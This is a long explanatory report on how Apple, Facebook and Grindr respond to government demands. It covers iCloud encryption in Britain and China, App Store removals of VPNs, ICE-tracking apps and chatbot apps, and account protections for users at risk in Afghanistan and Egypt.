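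The company loses a useful excuse, because as long as American law forbids it to hand over content, it can refuse without appearing to defy the government asking. Leaving the country also becomes harder. China brought Apple about $55 billion a year, a fifth of its revenue, when the Times published its investigation, and a company with that much at stake will find the next demand harder to resist, whether for data or for the removal of apps.

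Foreign governments can also lose access to user data. An American prosecutor investigating a drug supplier in Guangzhou could once have served a warrant on Apple for the supplier's iCloud files. Now that GCBD owns the data, the prosecutor may have to ask the Chinese government. A local operator can therefore protect a Chinese user from the United States while exposing him to China, and only the user knows which government is the greater threat to him.

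No public case appears to show that China jailed a dissident because of iCloud data from Guizhou, or that Saudi Arabia jailed one because of data from Google's cloud region there. This is weak reassurance, because political trials in both countries are often secret and police rarely explain how they identified someone. In an older case, Yahoo gave Chinese police account records that linked an email to the office of the journalist Shi Tao. In 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for the email, which sent a foreign website the government's instructions on covering the anniversary of the Tiananmen killings.

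Apple could make such cases easier to detect. It already publishes which law each government cites when demanding an app's removal. If it did the same for account requests, and stated whether the figures include GCBD's disclosures, outsiders could see how many of the 293 requests concerned fraud and how many concerned "subversion".

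## Apple's encrypted backups in the United Kingdom

Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection, an optional encryption setting, from Britain in February 2025. Two weeks earlier, The Washington Post had reported that the British government had secretly ordered the company to keep a way into its users' data. New users in Britain can't turn the setting on, though customers in mainland China still can, according to Apple's terms. A democratic government thus seems to have left British users with a weaker safeguard than Apple's customers elsewhere.

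### Who holds the keys

Suppose a campaigner in Leeds photographs documents that a civil servant leaked to her, and her iPhone copies the pictures to iCloud. By default, Apple keeps the encryption keys in its data centres and can decrypt the pictures when it receives a valid warrant.

If she turns on Advanced Data Protection, her phone makes Apple's data centres delete those keys. Apple's *Advanced Data Protection for iCloud* calls the deletion "immediate, permanent, and irrevocable". The phone then creates new keys, which Apple never holds, for whatever she saves next. Apple still stores the encrypted pictures and could hand them over, but neither Apple nor the police could read them.

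Apple's servers can't turn off Advanced Data Protection once a user has enabled it. Only one of the user's own devices can do that, and it then uploads the old and new encryption keys to Apple together. Apple can then access the files she saved while the setting was on, as well as anything she adds later.

The setting also means that Apple can't recover her photos if she loses her devices and her recovery method fails. Apple requires her to name a recovery contact or create a recovery key before she turns the setting on. The risk of losing the photos is a good reason to leave it off by default.

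### The two orders

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a communications company a technical capability notice, which obliges the company to be able to comply with warrants. This can mean changing how a service works, but the notice itself doesn't give the government anyone's data. A current or former senior judge has to approve the notice, and the company mustn't reveal it without permission.

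On February 7, 2025, The Washington Post reported that Apple had received such a notice in January. According to the summary in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), the article described a demand for a blanket ability to read fully encrypted material, which had no known precedent in a major democracy. The newspaper expected Apple to stop offering encrypted storage in Britain, but noted that this wouldn't satisfy the demand, which also covered users in other countries. On February 21, Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users.

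American officials objected quickly. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, wrote on February 25 of her "grave concern" about a back door into Americans' data. Two days later, President Trump told The Spectator that this was "something, you know, that you hear about with China".

Apple took the government to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep the first hearing off the public court list. The judges refused, and on April 7 they revealed that Apple had brought a case about technical capability notices, without confirming that Apple had received one. By then, the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty had filed their own claim jointly with two individuals.

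On August 19 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to the protected data of American citizens. Apple didn't restore the setting in Britain, and it may not have been able to. The Financial Times reported on October 1 that the Home Office had issued a second order in September, this time for British users only. Two senior British government figures told the newspaper that Washington was no longer pressing London to back down. If the reports are right, American pressure secured an exemption for Americans but left British users roughly where they had been in February.

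The tribunal dismissed Apple's case soon afterwards, citing a change of circumstances. Apple filed a second claim in July 2026. After a hearing in September, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) ruled on November 19 that the public could know that Apple had received a notice. It hasn't decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, at least 22 months after Apple withdrew the setting.

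### What the tribunal confirmed and what newspapers reported

The ruling settles much less than some of the headlines about it suggested.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The government has given Apple a technical capability notice | Tribunal's finding |
| Ministers, senior officials or advisers authorised press briefings about it | Tribunal's inference |
| The first order covered users outside Britain | Newspaper reports and American officials' statements |
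| The second order covers only British users | Newspaper reports |
| Apple withdrew the setting because of an order | Widespread assumption, since Apple hasn't given its reason |
| The notice is lawful | Undecided |

Even campaigners who have followed the dispute closely are partly guessing. Privacy International acknowledges in *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* that it doesn't know for certain whether the reported events are connected.

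Within hours of the ruling, a government spokesperson said that Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so", according to Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. That is a modest demand for the default setting, because Apple already has the keys. But Apple doesn't have the keys of users who have turned on Advanced Data Protection, so it has no such ability to maintain. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) therefore interprets the statement to mean that Apple would have to get those users' keys back.

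### A back door, a withdrawal or an exit

EFF (2025) describes Apple as choosing between building a back door and blocking the feature in Britain. Apple could also, in principle, have stopped offering iCloud there.

To build a back door, Apple would have had to write software that made phones send it their keys, since its servers can't change the setting themselves. Even if this software had worked only on British accounts, every other government would have known, or could have found out, that Apple was able to get keys this way. If Egypt demands the keys of the journalist in Cairo today, Apple can truthfully reply that it doesn't have them and can't get them. If the British software existed, it could only say that it was unwilling to get them. The software would also have given hackers and foreign intelligence services a mechanism worth attacking.

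The back door would also have been worse for the campaigner in Leeds than having no setting. Her phone would have indicated that only she had the keys, so she might have backed up documents that she would otherwise have kept off the cloud.

Apple avoided this deception by withdrawing the setting, which left the software unchanged for the rest of the world. But the withdrawal also denied the protection to everyone in Britain who might have wanted it, nearly all of whom the police had no reason to investigate.

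Removing the setting in the United Kingdom also weakens protection for people abroad, because a shared folder loses end-to-end encryption if any member lacks the setting. If the journalist in Cairo shares her interview notes with an editor in London who can't turn it on, Apple holds the keys to that folder, however she has configured her own phone. When a company removes a safeguard in one country, users elsewhere can therefore lose its protection without knowing it.

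The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* describes Apple's withdrawal of the setting as effectively complying. That seems roughly right for an order limited to British users, except for those who had already turned the setting on. But if the reports of the first order's scope were accurate, withdrawal didn't comply with it, because users in France and Brazil kept their keys. Perhaps Apple was counting on Britain to drop the wider demand, which American pressure made likely.

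Leaving Britain would have been much more drastic. Liberty cites an estimate of about 40 million British iCloud users, taken from a lawsuit by the consumer group Which? and covering anyone who used the service over a seven-year period. The current number may be lower but must still be in the tens of millions. Most had probably never turned on the optional setting, so they would have lost a working service over a protection they didn't use. Many would have moved to other cloud companies that also hold their customers' keys.

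Withdrawal did the least harm of the three options, but it has a worrying side effect. Other governments have seen a secret order followed by the removal of a security feature from a whole country. A chatbot company that offered conversations it couldn't read would have to expect similar demands.

### What British users can still protect

New users in Britain can't get end-to-end encryption for ten kinds of data, including phone backups, photos, notes and voice memos. Apple says that iMessage, FaceTime and the fifteen kinds of data it protects this way by default, including health data and saved passwords, are unaffected.

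An ordinary iCloud backup still gives Apple the key to a user's messages. Advanced Data Protection prevents this by encrypting the backup as well. The campaigner can also prevent it by turning off iCloud Backup, after which her phone makes a new key for future messages. But she has little control over the backups of the people she writes to, which may contain the same conversations.

She can also back up her phone to a computer she controls and encrypt that backup, or encrypt sensitive files before she uploads them. Both work, but they take some skill, and if someone steals the computer she may have no backup. People who know the most about security are best able to replace the lost setting, and they probably include some of the criminals the government is worried about.

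Anyone in Britain who turned on Advanced Data Protection before February 21, 2025 still has it. Apple has said that these users will have to switch it off themselves to keep using their iCloud accounts, but as of November 19, 2026 it had not set a deadline. If it sets one, they should move sensitive files out of iCloud before switching the setting off, because their phones will then upload the keys to old files to Apple too, including files they saved when Apple had promised that it couldn't read them.

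### Warrants and spare keys

A government spokesperson argued that decisions about public safety must be made by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". A judge can authorise the police to search a criminal's home, car or post, and the spokesperson said the online world is no different. The government also said it never has direct access to a company's systems.

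This argument has considerable merit. Parliament passed the Act, and the crimes the spokesperson cited, including terrorism and child abuse, are serious. Apple had planned to detect abuse images another way, by scanning pictures on the phone before encryption, but shelved the plan in 2022 because of heavy criticism.

The alternatives to serving a warrant on Apple also have drawbacks. Police or spies can hack a suspect's phone, an option that two senior technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discussed in a 2018 essay. Hacking requires flaws in the phone's software, and a government that keeps those flaws secret leaves everyone else's phone vulnerable too. British police can also order a suspect to give up a password or face prison. That works without a back door, but it warns the suspect, and someone facing a long sentence for a worse crime may prefer the penalty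 for refusing.

A house search is a better comparison for a warrant than for a technical capability notice. A search warrant lets the police break into one house, while the reported notice is more like a rule that nobody in the country may buy a lock unless the locksmith keeps a spare key. The government can answer that Apple held the keys to almost everyone's photos until about two years before the order, and that it only wants this to continue. But people now store far more personal information in the cloud than they ever kept in a filing cabinet, and a thief who got into Apple's key store could steal data from millions of them at once.

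Apple has brought five grounds of challenge, and the tribunal can hear the first two entirely in public, according to *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Apple asks whether the power covers interception outside the United Kingdom, and whether the government can use it to regulate the security that a company offers its customers. The second question matters most for British users, because Apple may be able to restore the setting if it wins on that point. If it loses, any other company that offers device-only keys in Britain may receive a similar notice. Apple also argues that the notice interferes with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights more than its purpose requires.

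Privacy International and Liberty go further by challenging the system of notices itself, including its secrecy. According to their solicitors, Leigh Day, they have warned that political dissidents, religious minorities and LGBT+ people would be particularly exposed. Liberty (2026) also emphasises the danger from hackers, which applies even to people who are not in conflict with the British state.

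The appeal to elected government was weakest for the first order, which reportedly would have affected people worldwide who have no vote in Britain. That order might also have conflicted with Britain's data-sharing agreement with the United States, which forbids each country from intentionally targeting the other's citizens. The appeal is much stronger for an order limited to Britain. But the government doesn't appear to have published how many investigations Advanced Data Protection has obstructed. That number would help the tribunal and the public judge whether removing it for a whole country was justified.

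### Secrecy and the user

For 21 months, a British user who asked why the setting was gone could get no official answer. Apple's notice on its website gave no reason, and the law would have barred the company from confirming that a government order was the reason. In February 2026 the Information Commissioner, who rules on freedom of information disputes, decided that the Home Office did not have to say whether it held information about such an order (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

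The government calls its policy "neither confirm nor deny". It reasons that if officials denied notices that didn't exist and stayed silent about those that did, their silence would reveal which notices were real. The policy therefore works only if the government follows it consistently, which it hadn't done in Apple's case. The tribunal inferred that the government had authorised the briefings in which government sources confirmed the order to The Times and the Financial Times. The government had also let Apple brief the American attorney general, the vice president and their staff, while forbidding the company to discuss the matter in further detail with Congress. Members of the American government could therefore get information about British users' security that was unavailable to those users.

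The Home Secretary's evidence was thin. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) notes that she said leak investigations had identified no government source, but gave no details of the investigations. She also produced no assessment showing that the tribunal's April 2025 disclosures had caused damage. Judges usually give ministers wide latitude on national security, but these three concluded that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the notice. They pointed out that Google's chatbot would provide this information.

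British users learned that something had happened only because Apple chose a response they could see. If it had built a back door, the campaigner's phone would have looked the same, and Apple couldn't lawfully have warned her. She has the same problem if she moves her files to a competitor. A company that has never received a notice can say so, but if it says nothing, she can't tell whether it prefers not to comment or has already complied with one.

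One partial remedy is a public statement that a company would have to withdraw if it stopped being true. Apple tells British users that it has never built a back door or master key "and we never will". While that statement stays up, users have some evidence about their safeguards that doesn't depend on the Home Office. The law can stop Apple from describing a government notice, but it is much less clear whether the law could force Apple to keep publishing a false statement.

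The government could also be more open without helping suspects. It could disclose whether Apple is able to read accounts in general while keeping secret whose accounts the police are reading. Andrew Dwyer, an information security lecturer at Royal Holloway, argues that a notice that can remove encryption from millions of people is unlike a live operation and shouldn't get the same protection. The GCHQ officials wrote in 2018 that details of such schemes would probably come out anyway, and that criminals wouldn't simply switch services when they did.

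The tribunal accepts that publishing the whole notice, with all the evidence, would damage national security, and will decide later which details can be published. Users mainly need to know which services the notice covers, whether it applies to people outside Britain, and whether Apple has to recover the keys of users who still have the setting on.

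## Apps removed from Apple's store in Russia, China and the United States

Apple withdrew its own encryption setting from Britain, but governments more often ask it to remove other companies' apps. An AI provider can set generous rules for its users in a country and still have the app they use to reach it removed from Apple's store.

### How an app disappears from one country

Apple's App Store has 175 national versions, called storefronts. A developer submits an app once and chooses which countries to offer it in. As with iCloud, the country set in a user's account determines which version they get. To remove an app from Russia, Apple stops offering it to Russian accounts, while accounts in other countries, such as Kazakhstan, are unaffected.

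A student in Moscow may therefore be able to get the app by opening an account registered in Kazakhstan, if she can meet Apple's address and payment requirements.

A removed app usually keeps working on phones that already have it, but it gets no updates, and anyone who buys a new phone may be unable to install it again. The lack of updates is a particular problem for VPNs, which need frequent changes as censors learn to block them.

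Android phones generally let people install apps from a developer's website, but iPhones mostly accept apps only from Apple's store. Apple allows some alternatives in the European Union and a few other markets because local law requires it. EFF's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit discussed below, says that Americans have no such option unless they "jailbreak" the phone, which means breaking Apple's restrictions. Jailbreaking works only on certain older models and makes the phone much less secure.

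People can still use some removed apps as websites. In 2019 Apple removed HKmap Live, which showed where police were in Hong Kong, but noted that users could still add its website to their home screens, according to *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store* (Tsai, 2025). A chatbot can also run in a browser. A VPN is harder to replace, because a web page can't reroute the phone's other traffic. Users can set up some VPN connections in an iPhone's settings without an app, but they have to enter the details themselves.

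### What Apple's figures count

Apple removed 2,045 apps at governments' request in 2025. Russia accounted for 1,213 of them, followed by Vietnam (335), China (196), South Korea (108), India (54) and the United States (39), according to Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia’s internet regulator’s request in 2025*. The Russian figure rose from 7 in 2022 to 12 in 2023 and 171 in 2024.

China's lower number partly reflects how much Apple had already excluded, so these figures can't be read as a ranking of censorship. Apple removed VPNs from its Chinese storefront in 2017 and has kept them out since, according to *Unveiling the Extent of VPN App Removals by Apple* (2024) by AppleCensorship, a project of GreatFire, which monitors Chinese censorship. Apps that never get into the store can't add to the count of removals. Russia's number shows how quickly its storefront is changing.

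Apple doesn't name the apps. The Russian investigative outlet iStories believes most of the apps removed in 2025 were VPNs. This is plausible, since Google received 801 Russian demands that year to remove tools for getting around internet blocks. Demand for VPNs had surged as Russia blocked YouTube, WhatsApp, Telegram and other services.

The earlier removals also included political and news apps. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Apple reveals it bowed to Kremlin pressure to remove 190 apps* lists apps from the American-funded broadcaster Radio Liberty and from Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation. The foundation's app, Foton-2024, randomly picked one of Vladimir Putin's three opponents for the user to vote for.

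The laws that Apple lists for these demands give little indication of why Russia wanted an app removed. In 182 of the 190 removals between 2022 and 2024, the regulator, Roskomnadzor, cited the same law on blocking websites. That law covers grounds as different as incitement to terrorism and material from "undesirable organisations", a label Russia gives to many critics. Apple's report could therefore have the same entry for a terrorist's app as for a broadcaster's.

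Apple defended its compliance in late 2024 by saying that it might otherwise be unable to run a store in Russia. It added that the American government had encouraged it to stay, because keeping such services available helped democratic principles. Russians would lose a lot if the store closed, including security updates for ordinary apps. But VPNs give them access to much of what their government blocks, so each one Apple removes weakens its argument for staying.

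### Why GreatFire's count is higher

In early July 2024, Russian media reported that Roskomnadzor had ordered Apple to remove 25 VPN apps. AppleCensorship then checked which VPNs Russians could still find. It identified the apps by their names and descriptions, tested them in every storefront, and retested them in Russia in September. It used the dates of the last test in which an app was available and the first in which it wasn't to estimate when the app disappeared.

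By mid-September, 98 of the 348 VPN apps were missing from the Russian storefront.

| When the app became unavailable in Russia | VPN apps |
|---|---|
| Before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 | 14 |
| From the invasion to the end of February 2024 | 17 |
| Mid-May to mid-June 2024 | 1 |
| Early July 2024, up to July 7 | 13 |
| After July 7, up to August 11 | 30 |
| After August 11, up to September 18 | 15 |
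| Date uncertain | 8 |

Novaya Gazeta Europe counts about 98 VPNs among Apple's removals in 2024, but at least 31 were already missing before March. Some may never have been available in Russia, and some developers may have withdrawn theirs after the invasion. The 58 apps that disappeared between early July and mid-September are a fairer comparison with the 25 reported removals.

Developers probably didn't remove most of those 58 apps themselves. Several apps often disappeared on the same day, including about eight on July 8, and unrelated companies are unlikely to coordinate like that. AppleCensorship suggests that either Roskomnadzor understated its demands or Apple removed more than it was asked to.

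Roskomnadzor may simply have sent later orders that nobody reported, since the figure of 25 dates from the first days of July and 45 of the 58 apps disappeared after July 7. Apple's official total of 171 removals for 2024, published later, is large enough to include all 58. GreatFire's count therefore shows that the figure of 25 circulating that summer was far too low, but not that Apple's annual total was wrong. If Apple named the apps, outsiders could check whether it had removed any without an order.

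### ICEBlock

ICEBlock let iPhone users report where they had seen agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Other users within five miles got an alert, and reports expired after a few hours. The app had no accounts and didn't accept photographs. Its developer, Joshua Aaron, designed it so he wouldn't hold information that identified its users.

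Apple rejected ICEBlock at first. According to the EFF complaint, Apple's reviewers and lawyers then examined the app for about five weeks before approving it in April 2025. It had roughly 20,000 users in late June, when CNN featured it and senior officials began suggesting that Aaron might have committed a crime. By October it had more than a million users.

On September 24 a gunman fired at an ICE office in Dallas, killing two detainees. Officials said he had been targeting agents and had used similar apps in the days before, DW reported. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Homeland Republicans Press Apple, Google Over Apps Used to Track Law Enforcement* (2025), he had used ICEBlock itself. Aaron's lawyers reply that officials have never produced evidence that the app was responsible. An attacker could find a government office without an app, but live reports could plausibly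 help someone ambush agents elsewhere.

On October 2, Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that the Justice Department had contacted Apple that day "demanding" that it remove ICEBlock, and that Apple had done so. Apple described the decision as its own. *Apple Pulls ICE-Tracking Apps on Justice Department's Urging* (Welch and Strohm, 2025) quotes Apple's explanation that law enforcement had provided information about "safety risks". Apple told Aaron that ICEBlock broke its rule against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content" because people could use officers' locations to harm them.

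That rule is an odd one to apply to a map. Apple also kept Waze and its own Maps app in its store, and both let drivers report police. But Tsai was surprised that ICEBlock had lasted so long, because Apple already banned apps that warn of drink-driving checkpoints. The Dallas shooting gave Apple a reason to reconsider its approval, but Apple did not remove the app until eight days later, on the day the government demanded it. The timing suggests that the demand mattered a great deal.

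ICEBlock had no web or Android version. Aaron had been working on one for Android but stopped when Google removed similar apps. He has since lost access to ICEBlock himself because he replaced his iPhone.

Aaron sued Bondi and other officials in Washington in December 2025 (*Aaron v. Bondi*). Apple isn't a defendant, because the First Amendment restricts the government and doesn't stop a private company from refusing an app. Calvert (2026), in *Free Speech, Jawboning, and Aaron v. Bondi*, explains that Aaron must therefore show that officials coerced Apple, since they may lawfully try to persuade it. Whether they coerced Apple may depend on what they told it in private, which the Justice Department hasn't released.

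The government argues that Aaron is only assuming its criticism caused the removal, and that Apple had its own reasons. In a July 2026 letter to Representative Jamie Raskin, Apple attributed the decision to concerns about "agent safety", according to MacRumors' *Apple Explains Why It Removed ICE Tracking Apps Last Year* (2026). Sellers (2026) reports in *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety* that these included concerns raised by the Trump administration. Each side can use the letter, because it supports the claim that Apple had its own motive but also confirms that the administration's views played a part. Raskin challenged Apple's explanation in September.

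The court had not ruled on the government's motion to dismiss by mid-November 2026, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on *Aaron v. Bondi*. Aaron had won no relief more than a year after Apple removed his app from its store.

### The separate suit over Eyes Up

In October 2025, Apple removed Eyes Up, an app Mark Hodges created to store videos of ICE operations. The same month, Facebook disabled a group Kassandra Rosado ran for ICE sightings in Chicago. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, sued Bondi and the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, on behalf of Hodges and Rosado in February 2026.

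| | ICEBlock | Eyes Up |
|---|---|---|
| What the app does | Alerts people to agents nearby | Archives videos of operations |
| Case | *Aaron v. Bondi*, Washington | *Rosado v. Bondi*, Chicago |
| Filed | December 8, 2025 | February 11, 2026 |
| Court's action | No ruling by mid-November 2026 | Preliminary injunction on April 17, 2026, made permanent in November |

Judge Jorge Alonso found that Hodges and Rosado would probably win. AppleInsider reported that officials had demanded the removals instead of asking the companies to investigate, and had hinted at prosecution if the companies refused. Alonso issued the detailed injunction on May 5 and on August 4 rejected the government's attempt to have the case dismissed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*.

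FIRE's *Federal officials agree to end censorship of Facebook group and app* announced that the government agreed on November 12 to make the injunction permanent. Officials must stop pressing Apple and Facebook to suppress Hodges's app and Rosado's group, and notify the companies of the ruling. The injunction doesn't cover ICEBlock. Aaron can cite Alonso's reasoning, but a judge in Washington doesn't have to follow it, and the government can argue that live locations are more dangerous than archived videos.

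Hodges's victory doesn't oblige Apple to restore his app, Eyes Up, to its store. Apple had denied his appeal, and in mid-November the app was still available through its own website and Google Play, according to The Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026). If Apple keeps it out now, it will have to rely on its own judgement. Excluding Eyes Up would be harder to defend than excluding ICEBlock, because Hodges says his app gives no real-time locations and videos are vetted before they are published.

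Apple had never reported removing an app at the American government's request before 2025, according to the EFF complaint. It isn't clear whether the 39 apps it reported for that year include ICEBlock and Eyes Up. Apple says both broke its rules, so it might not have counted either as a government removal.

### What a developer can do about a removal

If Apple removes a VPN made in St Petersburg, its developer can appeal to Apple, but she has little to argue if Roskomnadzor ordered the removal under Russian law. She could challenge the regulator in a Russian court, but she would have little hope of winning and would draw official attention to herself as the maker of a tool for evading censorship. She can no longer turn to the European Court of Human Rights either, because Russia left its jurisdiction in September 2022.

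Hodges could sue serving cabinet members and get an injunction in just over two months. That is an advantage of living under independent courts, although Aaron's longer wait shows that it isn't dependable. Even if an American developer wins, the court may only stop the government from pressuring Apple, which could still exclude the app. The Russian developer can at least keep selling her VPN in other storefronts.

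Apple could better protect American developers by requiring a binding legal order before it removes an app at a government's request. Bondi has publicly mentioned a demand, but no court order or law requiring Apple to comply. Apple could still remove apps that break its own rules, but it would have to justify each removal without relying on the government's opinion. The same policy would do almost nothing for Russian VPNs, because Roskomnadzor can issue as many lawful orders as it likes.

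### AI apps

Chatbots depend on the same stores. Shortly before China's rules on generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023, Apple removed from its Chinese store more than 100 apps that offered services like ChatGPT. It told developers that such services needed a Chinese licence. Many of the apps were unofficial, made by small developers who connected users to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI didn't serve China, so Apple wasn't overruling a decision by OpenAI to operate there. But people in China had been using these apps to get answers from OpenAI's models despite its policy. Apple closed that route for new users, and so enforced China's restrictions more effectively than OpenAI had enforced its own.

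The Berlin data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, tried to get DeepSeek's app removed from Apple's and Google's stores in Germany. She had concluded that the Chinese company was unlawfully sending German users' data to China, where the authorities could obtain it. In May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to fix this or withdraw the app from Germany, and it did neither. DeepSeek was difficult to fine because it had no office in the European Union. On June 27 she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act.

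A report of this kind requires the stores to review the app and decide whether to remove it. Neither company appears to have announced a removal in response. The complaint is therefore an example of a regulator asking a store to override an AI provider, but not evidence that the store will agree. Kamp was trying to protect Germans from a foreign government, and a rule that stores must always resist regulators would have prevented that too.

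Removing DeepSeek's app would also have left its website running. In February 2025, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea after the country's privacy regulator raised concerns. People who already had the app could keep using it, and others could still use the website. Downloads resumed in April.

A chatbot's website is less help if the state blocks it too. Suppose an AI provider refuses an Egyptian order to censor its chatbot. Egypt could ask Apple to remove the app from the Egyptian store and tell local networks to block the site. A journalist in Cairo would then need a VPN, which she would probably have to get from the same store. Russians already need a VPN to use ChatGPT and Claude, whose makers don't serve Russia. When Roskomnadzor orders Apple to remove a VPN there, Russians also lose a way to reach those chatbots, which the order may not have mentioned.

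A provider can depend less on Apple by giving its website the same privacy protections as its app, though not for every feature, since a model that runs entirely on the phone is much easier to deliver as an app. When Apple removes the app from a country's store, the provider could also warn existing users there inside the app, so that they know not to delete their copy and can look for another way to reach the service before that copy stops working.

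## Extra protection for users in danger, in Afghanistan and on dating apps

Governments have used Apple's national storefronts to take apps away from people. But a company that can treat countries differently can also give extra protection to users in a dangerous country, as Facebook did in Afghanistan in August 2021.

### Facebook after the fall of Kabul

The Taliban, the Islamist movement that had fought the American-backed government for almost 20 years, took Kabul on August 15, 2021. Afghans who had worked for that government or for foreign organisations often had years of evidence of that work on social media. *Afghans are forced to choose between staying safe & staying online* (Elliott, 2021) reports that many rushed to delete their accounts, although they could lose their contacts abroad. Khalida Popal, a former captain of the women's football team, urged players to erase their public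 identities, and human rights groups warned that the Taliban could trace people through their online connections.

Facebook's head of security policy, Nathaniel Gleicher, announced the company's response in a series of tweets on August 19, four days after the city fell (ThePrint, 2021). People in Afghanistan could now lock their profiles in one step, which stopped strangers from seeing their posts or downloading their profile photo. Facebook also temporarily hid the friend lists of all accounts in the country. Instagram, which Facebook owns, showed Afghan users alerts about protecting their accounts.

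Facebook hid the friend lists automatically, so users didn't need to know about the danger or find a setting, but the lock helped only those who switched it on. When Facebook introduced the lock in Myanmar, it also put a notice on each locked profile, which could attract attention.

According to Silicon Republic's *Facebook announces safety features for users in Afghanistan*, Gleicher credited activists, journalists and civil society groups with informing many of the tools. Facebook could also act quickly because the lock already existed. It had offered the feature in India and Bangladesh, particularly to help women facing harassment, and its response to crises became faster with practice:

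| Country | Start of the crisis | Profile lock announced | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | Coup, February 1, 2021 | March 31, 2021 | 58 days |
| Afghanistan | Fall of Kabul, August 15, 2021 | August 19, 2021 | 4 days |
| Ukraine | Russian invasion, February 24, 2022 | February 24, 2022 | Same day |

The Myanmar date comes from Facebook (2021) and the Ukraine date from Engadget's *Facebook turns on ‘lock profile’ tool for people in Ukraine* (2022). Meta, Facebook's parent company, also offered the profile lock in Russia, hid friend lists there, and made encrypted one-to-one Instagram chats available to all adults in Russia and Ukraine. Russians who opposed the war had most to fear from their own government, so Meta's measures in Russia are a close precedent for giving people more privacy because of where they live.

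In Afghanistan, these measures still left users exposed. A friendship appears on both people's friend lists, so hiding the list of a woman in Kabul didn't remove her from her cousin's list in London. Gleicher advised people abroad to hide their lists, but Facebook didn't do it for them. Other people's photos of her could also remain online. The Taliban were seizing phones at checkpoints to look for Western connections, according to Just Security's *How Social Media Interventions Can Aid Atrocity Prevention*. Locking a profile doesn't protect it from someone holding a phone that is already logged in. Surnames and faces, which can reveal someone's ethnicity, also stayed visible.

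The Taliban also rely on informers, who may already be a user's Facebook friends. *Criticism on social media, and online surveillance*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), describes informers in mosques and among neighbours, and arrests over critical posts as late as 2025. It also cites an expert who thinks the Taliban find it hard to trace anonymous accounts. If so, letting Afghans drop their real names might have protected them better than locking profiles under those names. Leigh (2023), in *The Afghanistan Human Rights Movement Post-Taliban Takeover*, recommended that platforms relax their real-name rules for this reason.

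Nobody has shown publicly how well the lock worked. A 2024 report from the Simon-Skjodt Center for the Prevention of Genocide, part of the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, found little public research on such tools and warned that companies need to test them long before a crisis. Facebook doesn't appear to have published how many Afghans locked their profiles. Even that number would be weak evidence of how many people the lock saved, because a Taliban fighter who searches for a name and finds nothing leaves no record.

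Other companies acted in the same week. LinkedIn hid its Afghan users' connections. Twitter worked case by case, according to *Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn secure Afghan users' accounts amid Taliban takeover* (Culliford, 2021). If people couldn't get into their accounts, Twitter offered to suspend the accounts until they could delete dangerous content. It also worked with the Internet Archive to speed up the removal of old tweets. This approach suited people with unusual problems, but they had to know whom to ask.

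### Grindr's hidden distances

Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay men, shows users how far away other people are, which is enough to find someone. If the app puts a man 300 metres away, he is somewhere on a circle of that radius around the person looking. A measurement from a second place gives another circle, which crosses the first at no more than two points, and a third measurement usually shows which point is his location. An attacker can take all three measurements without moving by giving Grindr false locations for himself. Egyptian police used essentially this method to find a user named Medhat, according to New America's *How Gay Hookup Apps Are Failing Their Users*.

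When people demonstrated the technique on users in Russia in 2014, Grindr at first replied that it didn't consider this a security flaw. Soon afterwards, PinkNews' *Grindr disables location data over security loophole* (2014) reported that Grindr would hide distance by default for anyone connecting from a list of countries that included Russia, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, Liberia, Sudan and Zimbabwe. As with Facebook's friend lists, users didn't have to ask for the protection.

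But Grindr still sorted people from nearest to farthest. In 2016 the security researcher Nguyen Phong Hoang found that this order could reveal the location of someone whose distance was hidden, as BuzzFeed News later reported. If an attacker has two fake accounts, one 200 metres from him and the other 400, and the target appears between them in the list, the target is between 200 and 400 metres away. The attacker can move the fake accounts closer together until he has a precise distance, then repeat this from other places to find the target's location.

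The list of countries had gaps too. The website Queer Europe found that Grindr still showed locations by default in 11 other places, including Turkey, Qatar, Malaysia and Indonesia, according to Fortune (2018). Any such list depends on someone at the company noticing a danger and updating the list.

In *Dating apps that track users from home to work*, the security firm Pen Test Partners reported that in 2019 it could still locate users of Grindr and three other apps, potentially exposing 10 million people. Grindr replied that it obscured locations in countries where LGBTQ people were at risk. Towleroad reported that Recon, one of the other apps, said it had changed its system to obscure users' precise locations, apparently in every country. Obscuring locations everywhere seems the better choice for a dating app, because users lose little if the locations they see are imprecise by a few hundred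 metres, and the company no longer needs to decide which governments are dangerous.

Hiding distance also can't stop a policeman who pretends to be a date. Nine years after it started hiding users' distances, Grindr (2023) called Egypt the most dangerous country in the world for its users. It said police there create false profiles and arrest the people they meet. In March 2023 it showed users in Egypt a warning that police were doing this, sometimes with accounts taken from people they had already arrested. Such a warning is useful because it describes a current tactic and reaches people before they agree to meet.

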